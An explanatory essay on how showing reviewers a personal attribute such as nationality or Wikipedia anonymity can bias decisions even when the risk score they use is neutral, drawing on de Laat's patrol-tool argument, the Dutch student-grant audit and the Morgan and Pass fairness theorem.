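# How showing a personal attribute to human reviewers can bias decisions even when the automated score is unbiased

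## How a score and a human reviewer share a decision

Courts, employers, banks, welfare agencies and online platforms use software to estimate how likely a person, application or account is to turn out to be a problem. A judge, recruiter, caseworker or moderator usually reads the estimate on a screen, next to other facts about the individual, and makes the final decision. Even systems called automated rarely run without any human judgment, according to the textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice*, and what looks like one decision is usually a series of small ones.

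Much of the debate about bias in these arrangements concerns whether the software learns old prejudices from old data. How the reviewer uses the score is a separate question. In a study of moderation on Wikipedia, *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) distinguish the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of the decision a person makes after seeing it. The two can differ when the screen also shows the individual's race, nationality, or other group membership, even if only whether they have registered an account. The philosopher Paul de Laat raised this concern about Wikipedia's anonymous editors in *Profiling vandalism in Wikipedia* (2016).

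### One account, four steps

Imagine an online marketplace on which anybody can open a shop. A new seller lists forty phones at well under the usual price.

The marketplace's software first computes a score, a number or flag that estimates how likely a case is to be a problem. It compares the shop with earlier ones and returns 0.62, a 62 percent chance of fraud. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain that a predictive model's raw output is a probability like this one, and that somebody must then choose the threshold at which "low risk" becomes "high risk". They treat this choice as a question of values because a low threshold catches more real offenders but also flags more harmless people. Such scores are informative but rough. One systematic review they cite covered six tools for deciding whom to release before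 trial and found values between 0.64 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means the tool perfectly separates those who go on to offend from those who do not.

The marketplace cannot examine every shop, so it next sends those scoring above 0.5 to a queue. Some organisations make staff take cases from the queue in order. Others let staff pick cases from a list, which means staff are using their own judgment before they open a file.

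In the third step, our reviewer looks at a screen showing the listings, the score, any complaints from buyers and the seller's nationality, which the marketplace knows because it collects identity documents. Nationality is a displayed attribute, which is a fact about a person's group or identity that the reviewer's screen shows. A designer added it to the screen and could remove it.

Finally, the reviewer decides whether to leave the shop open, ask for more documents or suspend it. The reviewer may have very little time for this. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, describes content moderators who have to assess flagged material within seconds.

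Bias can enter at several points, and the earliest is in the data, before the first step. If the marketplace's staff used to investigate sellers of one nationality more than others, its records will contain more proven fraud by that nationality, whatever the real rates were. Courts have the same problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that studies usually measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, but many crimes go unreported and the number recorded depends partly on police resources.

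The score can be biased too, even if it doesn't use the seller's nationality, because it may use a proxy, a fact from which one can guess a hidden attribute. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) gives part-time work as an example. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that a pension rule based on part-time employment discriminated indirectly by sex, because women made up more than 80 percent of Spain's part-time workers. A reviewer may also see a proxy, such as a name, on a screen that omits nationality.

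Reviewers then choose which cases to inspect, and finally judge each case. De Laat calls these two stages selection and inspection. A displayed attribute can influence the decision only at these stages, because a person has to see it first.

### The claim and its premises

In one sentence, the claim is that decisions can be biased even when the score behind them is not, because the screen shows reviewers an attribute to which they respond without good reason. It rests on four premises:

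1. The score is neutral between the groups.
2. The screen shows the reviewer which group the individual belongs to.
3. Reviewers respond to it, so that at the same score they treat the groups differently.
4. Nothing justifies the difference.

If all four hold, the outcome is biased although the score is not.

Suppose 1,000 sellers from each of two countries all have a score of 0.60, and exactly 600 in each group are frauds. Reviewers suspend 700 sellers from the first country and 500 from the second, and within each group they are no better than chance at telling frauds from honest sellers. They would then suspend 280 honest sellers and miss 180 frauds in the first group, and suspend 200 honest sellers and miss 300 frauds in the second. An audit of the software alone would find nothing wrong, because sellers in both groups had the same score and the same fraud rate.

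Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the software's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for the recorded facts it receives, such as age and criminal history. They write the judge's own prediction as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*). Here *U* stands for relevant facts that the software lacks, such as a defendant's remorse, and *ε* stands for noise, which includes the judge's fatigue and striking cues that carry little or no information, such as demeanour. A personal attribute such as a seller's nationality can enter *g* even if it is missing from *X*. Much of the dispute is then about whether the attribute belongs in *U*, as useful information, or in *ε*, as a cue that is merely conspicuous. The attribute may also be in *X* already, in which case a reviewer who reacts to it risks counting the same fact twice.

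A score can be neutral in one sense but not in another, so anyone who calls it neutral has to say which sense they mean. Checking what the screen shows is easy, but establishing that reviewers respond to the attribute itself is much harder, because the files of two groups can differ in many other ways that reviewers also see. A gap in decisions between groups with equal scores is a reason to suspect bias, but it does not by itself identify the cause.

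The premise about justification depends partly on a fact, the group's base rate, which is the share of its cases that really are problems. If 30 in every 1,000 sellers from a country commit fraud, that group's base rate is 3 percent. De Laat estimated that about 8.5 percent of all human edits to the English Wikipedia were vandalism, or some 7,500 edits a day. When base rates differ between groups, group membership gives some information about a case, but it may add nothing to a score that has already used membership or facts closely tied to it.

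The premise is also partly legal and moral. Nationality is a protected attribute, meaning the law restricts unequal treatment based on it. Holstege and colleagues' list of the main protected attributes in EU law also includes race and ethnicity, sex, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation, and marital or family status. A reviewer who suspends shops more readily because their owners are foreign may be breaking the law even if foreign owners do cheat more often. Being new to a website or anonymous on it is not protected in this way. TeBlunthuis and colleagues note that discrimination against newcomers does not raise the same legal concerns as discrimination by race or religion, and that online communities may decide for themselves which attributes to protect.

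### Two motives for treating groups differently

Economists sort discrimination by its motive. Taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker modelled in 1957, comes from disliking one group or preferring another. A reviewer might suspend a foreign seller's shop because he dislikes foreigners. Someone with this motive will accept worse results to act on it, such as losing an honest seller's fees. Statistical discrimination comes from beliefs about a group's average. A reviewer who doesn't dislike foreigners might suspend the same shop because she thinks sellers from that country are more often frauds.

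Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the statistical theory of discrimination in the early 1970s. *Testing discrimination in practice* gives two conditions for its simplest form. The outcome must be distributed differently in the two groups, and the other available facts must predict it imperfectly, as they almost always do. The best predictions for two otherwise identical people from different groups will then differ. This result assumes accurate beliefs, but a reviewer can act on an exaggerated or false belief about a group.

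It is hard to tell from outside whether someone discriminates out of hostility or uses an attribute to guess at something else. The chapter describes an experiment in which trained testers bargained for cars at about 150 American dealerships. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than those made to white men. The gap could reflect animus, but dealers could also have been using race to guess how much a customer was prepared to pay, and the study found tentative evidence for this. The claim that displaying an attribute can bias reviewers does not depend on the motive. It requires only that a reviewer respond to the attribute without justification, whether out of hostility or a mistaken sense of the odds.

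### A real chain of decisions: Dutch student grants

Between 2012 and 2023, DUO, the Dutch government's student finance agency, checked whether students who received a grant for living away from home had really moved out. Holstege and colleagues describe a simple rule-based score that used only the student's type of education, age and distance to the parents' address, and not nationality or origin. An employee then went through a region's list in order of score and chose by hand whom to check, following written instructions. Inspectors made home visits, and DUO decided whether the student had misused the grant.

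*Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report by the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit, used grouped data from the national statistics office to follow students of different origins through this chain. In the 2014 data, which cover nearly 250,000 students, the score marked students with a non-European migration background as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff selected them for a home visit 6.2 times as often. Among students the score had marked as high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected, and in the low-risk category they were 1.8 times as likely. Students with a non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found no misuse.

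So manual selection widened a gap that the score had created. However, the case does not prove the claim about displayed attributes. The score was not neutral, because vocational education and living close to one's parents both correlate strongly with a non-European background. Students in the same risk category may also have had different scores. The foundation found no indication that individual officials were prejudiced. The work instructions could have produced much of the gap, for instance by exempting student housing from visits, and staff also considered whether the student was living with relatives. The investigation did not cover how the disparity in manual selection arose.

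Algorithm Audit found a "magnifying-glass effect", in which DUO checked students with a migration background more closely and so recorded more misuse among them. A new score trained on those records would reproduce the effect. Algorithm Audit could not say whether these students actually misused the grant more often, because the random sample was too small to give a base rate independent of the checks. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

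### How this differs from automation bias

People often warn that human reviewers trust automated systems too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It adds that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong suggestion without checking it, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestions were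 wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

On the marketplace, a reviewer with automation bias would suspend the phone seller over a score of 0.62 even though the file contains invoices that prove the phones are genuine. He would do the same to a seller of any nationality. If every reviewer followed a neutral score, the decisions would be as neutral as the score.

A reviewer who sees a personal attribute, such as whether a seller is foreign or local, may let it change how she uses the score. She may depart from the score, suspending a foreign seller at 0.55 and sparing a local one at 0.70. Or she may interpret the same score differently, taking 0.62 as confirmation of her suspicions about the foreign seller but as a probable false alarm about the local one. This differs from algorithm aversion, in which a reviewer can distrust the score equally for everyone. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty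 Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes algorithm aversion as discounting a program's forecasts after seeing it err, even when it still does better than the human alternative.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence that judges over-rely on risk scores. In the first randomised field trial of a pretrial tool, judges who received its recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time. Some of the other decisions may have rested on good information that the software lacked, so departing from the recommendations is not in itself evidence of prejudice. But human review does not correct unfairness by default. The EDPS reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending worked with either a system designed to reduce bias or one that was not. The researchers found no tendency for them to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones.

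The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one fault can worsen the other. Romeo and Conti recommend countering automation bias with designs that push people to verify the machine's advice independently. A reviewer who does this will spend longer on the rest of the screen, which on the marketplace includes the seller's nationality.

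## The original argument: anonymous editors on Wikipedia

De Laat, of the University of Groningen, built his argument around the volunteers who protect the English Wikipedia from vandalism. Anyone can edit most of its articles, with or without an account. Wikipedians call people who edit without one anonymous editors, or "anons". The name is a little misleading because, until Wikipedia introduced temporary accounts, it published these editors' IP addresses, which reveal a rough location, while registered editors could use a pseudonym.

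The argument began as a short passage in de Laat's *The use of software tools and autonomous bots against vandalism* (2015). He had spent time as a patroller, one of the volunteers who check new edits, because he saw no other way to find out how the software behaved in practice. A year later he expanded the passage into a full paper.

### Huggle and STiki

ClueBot NG, a fully automatic bot, screened new edits first. It scored each one on about 300 features and reverted (undid) those above a very high threshold. According to de Laat, it wrongly reverted at most one legitimate edit in 1,000. Patrollers handled the rest, and about 800 trusted users had permission to use Huggle and STiki, two of the most powerful patrolling tools.

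Huggle scored edits using simple hand-written rules, in particular by counting "bad words", and put the highest-scoring ones at the top of a queue. It also placed a coloured square in front of suspect edits. Grey meant the editor was anonymous, and green, yellow, orange and red stood for four levels of earlier warnings. Patrollers could choose any edit from the queue, and when they opened it, they could again see whether the editor was anonymous.

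STiki gave patrollers much less freedom. *STiki* (West, Kannan and Lee, 2010) describes a tool that finds likely vandalism without analysing the text of an edit. The first version used ten facts about the edit's circumstances, including the time of day, the length of the editor's comment and the time since the editor last vandalised something. By the time de Laat studied STiki, its score also used anonymity. Patrollers received five edits at a time and had to judge them in order, marking each as vandalism, a good-faith mistake or innocent, or pass. The tool had no coloured squares and hid almost everything about the editor, but it showed whether the editor was anonymous.

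STiki's patrollers commonly classed between 15 and 25 percent of the edits they saw as vandalism, well above the 8.5 percent that de Laat would expect from a random sample. Most of the edits in the queue were still acceptable, and telling them apart from vandalism could be difficult. De Laat once reverted an edit that had removed several paragraphs without explanation, and had to apologise because the article's editors had agreed on the removal. Some patrollers reverted as vandalism 5 percent of the edits they were shown, and others 80 or 90 percent. None of them could choose their edits, so the decisions clearly depended a lot on the individual patroller. De Laat suspected that some were treating the work as a computer game.

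### What de Laat took from Schauer

The framework comes from Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar who defended profiling when many of his colleagues condemned it. He starts from the claim that everybody generalises. In Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), he says that an insurer charges a sports-car owner based on the habits of typical sports-car owners, even if this owner drives carefully and could prove it.

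Officials who cannot inspect everyone also need some way to choose whom to inspect. Herrington (2004), in *Can Stereotyping, and Profiling, Ever Be Good Things?*, a review of Schauer's book on profiling, points out that customs officers relied on rules of thumb long before anyone wrote a profile down. Once a profile is written, others can check whether each factor predicts smuggling. It also limits what an official can do on a hunch. "Generalization disempowers individual discretion when discretion is not to be trusted," Schauer says in Harvard Gazette's *Schauer* (2003).

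In an earlier book, *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer conceded that rules are less fair than good case-by-case judgment. A restaurant's ban on dogs, for example, excludes well-behaved dogs but does not cover snakes. He defended rules because they make decisions predictable and stable, save effort and restrain erratic officials. De Laat thinks that even the concession about fairness does not apply to profiling on Wikipedia, because a profile only determines which edits to inspect. Patrollers cannot inspect them all, and in his view no sample is fairer than another, though some contain more vandalism.

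This conclusion seems premature, because inspectors make mistakes, and a group they inspect more often will suffer more of those mistakes even if they judge every case by the same standard. Selection alone can also do harm, as it did to the Dutch students with a non-European background who received more home visits that found nothing.

De Laat's case against the patrol tools depends on a warning that Schauer included in his defence. A good profile combines many factors, but officials tend to focus on the ones they can see. Schauer says that flight attendants who were nervous about youngish Middle Eastern men after the attacks of September 11, 2001, had much more reason to fear a paroled explosives expert who belonged to a militia and had paid cash for a one-way ticket. But they could not tell that a passenger was on parole by looking at him. The visibility of race and ethnicity, Schauer writes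 in Harvard Magazine, "may produce, among other things, the conditions of their frequent overuse."

An official can overuse a trait in this sense without being hostile to the group or believing anything false about it. Schauer uses the word "hassling" for officers who stop black travellers out of simple animosity, and he doesn't consider that profiling. An official may also give a trait too much weight when it really does predict misconduct. This is why the idea suits anonymous editors, who by all accounts do vandalise more than registered ones.

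### Overselection and overinspection

If the score already combines the known warning signs, including anonymity, about as well as anyone can, a patroller who becomes more suspicious on seeing that an edit is anonymous counts the same fact twice. De Laat called this a subtle "multiplier effect" in his first article and divided it into two parts in 2016.

Overselection means reviewing anonymous edits ahead of edits that the score ranks higher. If a Huggle patroller has time for twenty edits, and the top twenty each have a 25 percent chance of being vandalism, she can expect to catch five cases of vandalism. If she skips down the queue to twenty anonymous edits, marked by grey squares, with a 15 percent chance each, she can expect to catch three. The 15 percent already takes the editors' anonymity into account, so she gains nothing by also selecting for it. De Laat thought the colours for earlier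 warnings were an even greater temptation because they appeared throughout the queue.

Overinspection means giving an anonymous edit extra scrutiny and less benefit of the doubt after opening it. STiki's fixed queue ruled out overselection, but it could not prevent overinspection as long as patrollers saw which editors were anonymous. The extra scrutiny and the reduced benefit of the doubt can have opposite results, though de Laat treats them as one habit. A patroller who takes longer over an edit may discover that it was fine, as de Laat would have done with the deleted paragraphs, but one who needs less evidence to revert an anonymous edit than a registered user's will undo more good work.

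A fully automatic bot can do neither of these things. ClueBot NG computed a score, compared it with the threshold, and either reverted the edit or left it alone. The score could be unfair to anonymous editors, but their status could not affect the decision again after the score was computed.

De Laat also finds no fault with patrollers who use one or two simple filters and no score because, he argues, they have no elaborate profile to distort. That is hard to reconcile with Schauer, whose examples include police officers working from instinct. In his first article, de Laat himself mentions a website that showed only anonymous edits, live from around the world. Someone who patrolled only from that site could easily give anonymity far too much weight.

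De Laat gives reasons to expect that patrollers behaved like this, but no measurements. He had read many discussions in which Wikipedians vented their anger at vandals and wrote about anonymous editors as if they were much the same people. Patrollers may also have been influenced by the advice they received. TeBlunthuis and colleagues quote a manual that advises Wikipedia editors to "consider the source" when estimating whether an edit is vandalism. This is sensible if the patroller has no other information, but if the patroller is working through a queue that already takes the source into account, following the advice means counting the source twice.

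It is also unclear how much weight anonymity deserved. De Laat reports that anonymous editors made 97 percent of vandalistic edits and guesses that they were up to 20 times as prone to vandalism as registered editors. In 2015 he had put anonymous editors' share of all edits at about 15 percent. These figures are inconsistent. Out of 1,000 edits, 85 would be vandalism, and 82 of those would come from the 150 anonymous edits. More than half of anonymous edits would then be vandalism, compared with 3 of the 850 registered ones, a ratio of about 180 rather than 20. De Laat warns that his numbers are not very accurate. They are good enough to show that anonymous editors vandalised more, but showing that patrollers gave anonymity too much weight requires knowing roughly what the right weight was.

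### Hiding the trait and removing it from the score

De Laat makes two complaints and proposes a remedy for each. The first complaint is about accuracy. Overusing a trait spoils a well-tuned profile, so patrollers catch fewer vandals. De Laat's remedy is to hide the trait. He proposes that Huggle's developers drop the colours for anything the score already uses or, better still, put everything relevant into the score and abolish the colours. He also wants both tools to show patrollers an edit without revealing whether its author has an account. Schauer had not considered this option. He was thinking of airport officials, who meet passengers face to face, and a trait is much easier to hide on a screen.

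The score does not need to change for the sake of accuracy. De Laat calls removing anonymity from the calculation a drastic measure that could cripple the profiling, and he sees no need for it if developers can prevent overuse by changing the display. He applies the same reasoning to earlier warnings. He argues that patrollers should not see them as colours in the queue, but that the score should keep using them because nobody can reasonably object to treating a past warning as a warning sign.

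The second complaint is moral and applies only to anonymity. De Laat maintains that Wikipedia has rested from the beginning on a "social contract" under which registered and unregistered contributors are equal citizens. Some people edit without an account because they are just passing by. Others, he says, may be involved in political controversies and feel safer that way. The community has debated compulsory registration for years and still allows unregistered editing, so in his view it cannot put all unregistered editors under special surveillance just because some of them misbehave. He therefore wants anonymity removed from the scores of Huggle, STiki and ClueBot NG, and from every screen that patrollers use.

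De Laat models his proposal on airport security. In 1997 a White House commission chaired by Al Gore recommended that profiles for screening passengers leave out race, religion and national origin, whether or not they would help. De Laat follows Schauer in calling this mandatory underuse, and he accepts that it sacrifices some accuracy. He expects the loss to be small on Wikipedia because the scores use many other features (more than ten in STiki and about 300 in ClueBot NG), though he admits he has no hard data. But the number of features is a poor guide to how much any one of them contributes, and elsewhere in the paper he lists anonymity among the indicators that have remained strong over the years.

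De Laat's test is whether the community is already divided over a trait, so he would leave some traits in the score. STiki also treated an edit as more suspicious if it came from the United States, Canada or Australia, or if somebody made it on a weekday around lunchtime, when bored pupils and office workers are online. De Laat would keep both factors because he saw no national tensions among Wikipedians that the score could inflame, and people who edit at lunchtime do not think of themselves as a group. His test therefore allows the score to count a person's country against them but not their lack of an account, which is roughly the reverse of what a lawyer would expect.

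Later researchers have tended to merge de Laat's two complaints. TeBlunthuis and colleagues, who later measured how moderators treat unregistered editors, drew on his work when they chose the word "overprofiled" for people whose visible traits attract undue scrutiny. They say he considers the overuse of anonymity as a signal unethical and contrary to Wikipedia's founding principles. In the 2016 paper, de Laat treats overuse as a problem of efficiency. His objection on principle is to targeting anonymous editors at all, and it would hold even if every patroller gave anonymity exactly the weight it deserved.

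### What happens when the score ignores anonymity

The two remedies are in tension. De Laat describes an ideal version of Huggle in which the colours show none of the traits used in the score. Patrollers could then use the colours to choose among the edits in the queue without distorting anything, since no trait would count twice. He says that with skilful judgment, they could only improve on the score.

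If the score no longer uses anonymity, as his second remedy requires, but patrollers can still see it on the screen, then by his own reasoning it gives them useful information that the score lacks. Anonymity predicts vandalism, so a patroller who takes it into account should catch more vandals than one who simply follows the queue. Accuracy is then largely gone as a reason to hide the trait, and may even be a reason to show it. If patrollers still ought not to see it, the reason has to be the social contract.

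Part of the accuracy argument survives. A score that ignores anonymity may still use facts that tend to accompany it, so a patroller who reacts to the missing account will count some of the same information twice. De Laat himself raises the problem of hidden correlations at the end of the paper, and his ideal version of Huggle depends on patrollers being skilful. People can also give a trait too much weight without counting it twice. Schauer's flight attendants had no score in front of them, and he still thought they were worried about the wrong passengers.

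This limits what the Wikipedia case can show about neutral scores. Huggle and STiki both counted anonymity as a warning sign before any human was involved, and double use, the mechanism de Laat describes most carefully, requires a score that does so. Extending his conclusion to a score that excludes the trait would require evidence that reviewers give the trait too much weight even when the score hasn't already counted it.

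De Laat briefly mentions that patrollers' decisions also trained the software. West and colleagues explain that STiki learned from edits that administrators had rolled back and from its own users' verdicts. If those people selected too many anonymous edits and judged them too harshly, the training data would overstate vandalism by anonymous editors and bias later scores against them. De Laat thinks the recorded link between anonymity and vandalism is partly real and partly a result of such bias, and that someone would have to separate the two before correcting the score. If he is right, the "optimal" profile that patrollers are supposed to be spoiling was already somewhat biased before they used it.

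### Objections from Wikipedians

The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, reviewed the paper soon after it appeared, in *AI-generated articles and research ethics; anonymous edits and vandalism fighting ethics*. The reviewer found de Laat generally well informed but noted that he seemed not to have tried to study whether overuse actually occurs. This criticism of the first half of the argument is fair. De Laat shows that the tools made overuse possible, and his reading of the community makes it plausible, but he recommends redesigning the screens without knowing how large the problem is.

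The reviewer criticized the social contract argument more strongly, saying de Laat had provided no evidence for it. Letting almost anyone edit without registering is one of Wikipedia's founding principles, and the reviewer strongly supports it. But the idea that all editors are of "equal stature" seemed to him to be de Laat's own invention. By long-standing consensus, people without an account could not create new articles or vote in elections for administrators, and he considered most such restrictions much more serious than extra attention from patrollers.

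De Laat partly answers this by distinguishing a condition of access from a social distinction. A rule that only registered users may create articles restricts one action, and anyone can meet it by opening a free account, whereas treating all unregistered people as suspects is a judgment about what they are like. Even so, a community that denies people a vote does not treat them as equal citizens in any ordinary sense, and de Laat says the only choice is between full citizenship and none. On that view, Wikipedia had already broken the contract long before patrol tools existed.

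The reviewer also complained that de Laat had missed an existing debate. The year before, the researchers behind ORES, a newer scoring service for Wikipedia, had begun discussing its possible bias against anonymous editors. De Laat does mention ORES, but only as a system that would need the same treatment as the others.

Readers of the review added their own objections, mostly as comparisons. One compared patrolling to a highway patrol that watches all the traffic and goes after the car weaving between lanes, while most drivers never know they were watched. He also pointed out that Wikipedians recognise three groups, unregistered editors, new accounts and trusted regulars, and that new accounts may be treated worst. Vandalism that would usually get an unregistered editor blocked for 31 hours would get a new account blocked indefinitely. He challenged academics who disliked the arrangement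 to give up the key fobs that let them into their buildings by the side door.

The comparison with newcomers is awkward for de Laat, who had written in 2015 that patrollers may reasonably focus on new accounts because a contributor doesn't have to receive full trust straight away. The same reasoning would seem to cover unregistered editors, who have no account on which to build up a record. He replies in a footnote that anonymous editors are not necessarily new, because many IP addresses belong to schools and other institutions whose members have been editing for a long time. Another reader used that fact against him, arguing that when many people share an address, warnings do not reach the right person and a vandal can move to another address.

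That reader also compared patrolling to picking up broken glass in the playgrounds of a poor neighbourhood, which makes them better even if the playgrounds in rich neighbourhoods have just as much glass. This has some force as a defence of selection, but it assumes that everything the volunteer picks up is glass. The worry about overinspection is that patrollers throw away good edits because of who made them.

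De Laat agrees with his critics that anonymous editors normally do not notice when somebody checks their work, and he does not think their position compares with that of black drivers whom the police stop repeatedly. He accepts that some innocent people will have their edits reverted and may never return, and that patrollers could become increasingly obsessed with chasing anons, but he estimates that the harm is small. He does not say how he arrived at this estimate. Research that TeBlunthuis and colleagues cite gives some reason to doubt it, at least for newcomers, who are less likely to keep contributing to a community after moderators sanction them, especially without a clear explanation.

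## What it means to call a score neutral

Most people who call a score neutral probably mean that it is calculated without the attribute. De Laat wanted this kind of neutrality for Wikipedia's patrol tools, which counted anonymity against an edit. Statisticians use at least two other definitions, and a score can meet one definition while failing the others. The choice of definition matters even when a reviewer has no prejudice and only wants to avoid serious mistakes, because with some kinds of neutral score she still has good reason to use the attribute on her screen.

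### Three definitions

An attribute-blind score does not use the attribute as an input. This is easy to check from the list of inputs, but it guarantees little about the results, as the Dutch student-grant case showed. Even with such a score, a reviewer who wants to be accurate has a reason to use the attribute whenever it predicts the outcome and the other inputs don't fully account for the difference. In criminal justice, as *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) points out, base rates differ far more between men and women than between races. If a score that ignores sex gives the same number to a man and a woman with the same record, it probably understates his risk or overstates hers, and a judge who cared only about accurate prediction would correct for that.

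A score has equal error rates if each group has the same share of good cases wrongly flagged and the same share of bad cases missed. The news organisation ProPublica used this standard to criticise COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Morgan and Pass (2018) report in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* that, among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.85 percent of black defendants had received a score of 5 or more, compared with 23.45 percent of white defendants.

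A score is calibrated within groups if a given score means the same real probability whichever group the person belongs to. With such a score, if 60 percent of the foreign sellers who score 0.60 turn out to be frauds, so do 60 percent of the local sellers who score 0.60.

Equal error rates concern how the software treats people given the truth about them, while calibration concerns what is likely to be true of a person given their score. A reviewer sees the score before she knows the truth, so calibration matters more directly to her.

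### A flag with equal error rates

Suppose the marketplace has 1,000 sellers from country A and 1,000 from country B. Twenty percent of A's sellers and 10 percent of B's are frauds. The software flags 80 percent of the frauds and 20 percent of the honest sellers from each country, so the flag has equal error rates. It is also attribute-blind, because the software does not use nationality.

| | Country A | Country B | Both |
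|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Honest sellers | 800 | 900 | 1,700 |
| Frauds flagged | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Honest sellers flagged | 160 | 180 | 340 |
| Chance that a flagged seller is a fraud | 50% | 31% | 41% |

A flagged seller is less likely to be a fraud in B than in the other country because B has fewer frauds to catch and more honest sellers to flag by mistake.

Our reviewer suspends a shop if the chance of fraud is above 40 percent, which is sensible if missing a fraud is one and a half times as bad as suspending an honest seller. If the screen shows nationality, she suspends all 320 flagged sellers from A and none of the 260 from B. A fifth of the honest sellers from A lose their shops, while everyone from B, including every fraud, keeps theirs. If the screen hides nationality, she knows only that 41 percent of flagged sellers are frauds. She then suspends all 580,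 so her decisions have the same error rates as the flag, which are equal for A and B.

By her own standard, she does better when she can see nationality. If she gains three points for each fraud she suspends and loses two for each honest seller she suspends, she scores 480 − 320 = 160 points with nationality shown and 720 − 680 = 40 without it.

This case complicates the claim that displaying an attribute can bias decisions, because the reviewer treats people from the two countries differently at the same neutral score without being prejudiced or mistaken. Whether the outcome is biased depends entirely on whether greater accuracy justifies the difference in treatment.

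Whether she has a reason to use nationality depends on the threshold. Below 31 percent she would suspend every flagged seller anyway, and at 50 percent or higher she would suspend none. Between those values, the threshold also determines whom hiding nationality affects. At 40 percent, hiding it doesn't help A's sellers, and 180 honest flagged sellers from B lose their shops. At 45 percent, hiding it would lead her to suspend nobody, so A's 160 honest flagged sellers and 160 flagged frauds would all keep their shops.

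### Counting the base rate twice

Now suppose the developers replace the flag with a probability of fraud calculated separately for each country. The odds that a seller from A is a fraud are 200 to 800, or 1/4. Flags are four times as common among frauds as among honest sellers, so a flag multiplies the odds by four, which makes them even, a probability of 50 percent. For B, a flag raises the odds from 1/9 to 4/9, a probability of 31 percent. The screen now shows these probabilities for flagged sellers, and they are calibrated within groups.

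A reviewer who sees "50 percent" next to "country A" may remember that A has more fraud than average and raise the number. Across the marketplace, 15 percent of sellers are frauds, which is odds of 3/17. A's odds are 1.42 times that, and B's are 0.63 times. If she multiplies the odds on her screen by these ratios, she gets about 59 percent for A and 22 percent for B, which widens the real gap of 19 percentage points to 37. Her base rates and arithmetic are correct, but she has counted the base rates twice because the score already included them.

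If the screen had shown the pooled figure of 41 percent for every flagged seller, the same multiplication would have given her the right answers, 50 and 31 percent. So a reviewer cannot tell whether to adjust for nationality unless she knows how the software produced the number.

Double counting changes a decision only when it pushes a case across the threshold. At a threshold of 40 percent it makes no difference, because the double-counted estimates of 59 and 22 percent fall on the same sides of it as the correct estimates of 50 and 31. At 55 percent, the reviewer would suspend 160 honest sellers from A along with 160 frauds, when by her own standard she should have suspended nobody. At 25 percent, she would wrongly spare all the flagged sellers from B and miss 80 frauds. De Laat's complaint about using anonymity twice has the same structure, and judging by this example, the harm could range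 from zero to substantial, depending on where patrollers set their threshold.

### Morgan and Pass's theorem

The marketplace is an example of a general result. Morgan and Pass prove that if a score has equal error rates across groups, a rational reviewer who sees group membership will have a reason to treat the groups differently at the same score in some decisions. The only exceptions are when the groups' base rates are nearly equal or when prediction is perfect.

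To make "nearly" precise, they measure the distance between two probabilities *x* and *y* as

μ(*x*, *y*) = ln max(*x*/*y*, *y*/*x*).

The distance is 0 if the probabilities are equal and about 0.69 if one is double the other. A score satisfies ε-fair treatment if, for any two groups *X* and *Y*, any true class *c* (such as fraud or honest) and any score *o*,

μ(Pr(score = *o* | class *c*, group *X*), Pr(score = *o* | class *c*, group *Y*)) ≤ ε.

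When ε = 0, this condition is the same as equal error rates. The next definition concerns decisions where the payoff depends only on the person's class and the action taken. A score satisfies ε-rational fairness if, for every such decision, some rule that ignores the group comes within a factor of *e*^ε of the best possible payoff for every combination of group and score. A setting with two classes is ε-trivial if the groups' base rates are within ε of each other or the available facts separate the classes perfectly.

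The theorem covers values of ε up to about 3/2. If a score satisfies both ε-fair treatment and ε/5-rational fairness, the setting is 4ε-trivial. Conversely, every ε-trivial setting allows a score with exactly equal error rates and 2ε-rational fairness.

In the marketplace, one base rate is double the other, so the distance between them is 0.69 and the setting is not 4ε-trivial when ε is 0.17. For any imperfect score whose error rates match to within about 18 percent, there is therefore some decision in which ignoring nationality lowers the reviewer's payoff by more than 3 percent. That figure is a guaranteed minimum, and the loss can be larger with our flag.

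The proof begins with a reviewer who must choose between a risky action and a safe one. She can investigate a flagged seller, which is worth 1 if the seller is a fraud and 0 otherwise, or do other work that is always worth 0.39. That value is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a flagged seller is a fraud, which are 0.50 in country A and 0.31 in country B. She does best by investigating flagged sellers from A but not those from B. If she always investigates, or never does, she loses about 22 percent of the best payoff in one of the two countries. The best rule that ignores nationality is to toss a coin, which loses about 11 percent in each. A rule that ignores the group can therefore be close to optimal in every decision only if each score corresponds to nearly the same probability in both groups. Morgan and Pass call this property predictive parity.

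The rest follows from the definition of conditional probability. In each country,

odds of fraud at a given score = base-rate odds × (how often frauds get that score ÷ how often honest sellers get it).

Predictive parity makes the left side the same in both countries, and equal error rates make the ratio in brackets the same, so the base-rate odds must be the same too. The argument fails only if the score predicts perfectly, never giving the same value to a fraud and an honest seller, because the equation then involves division by zero.

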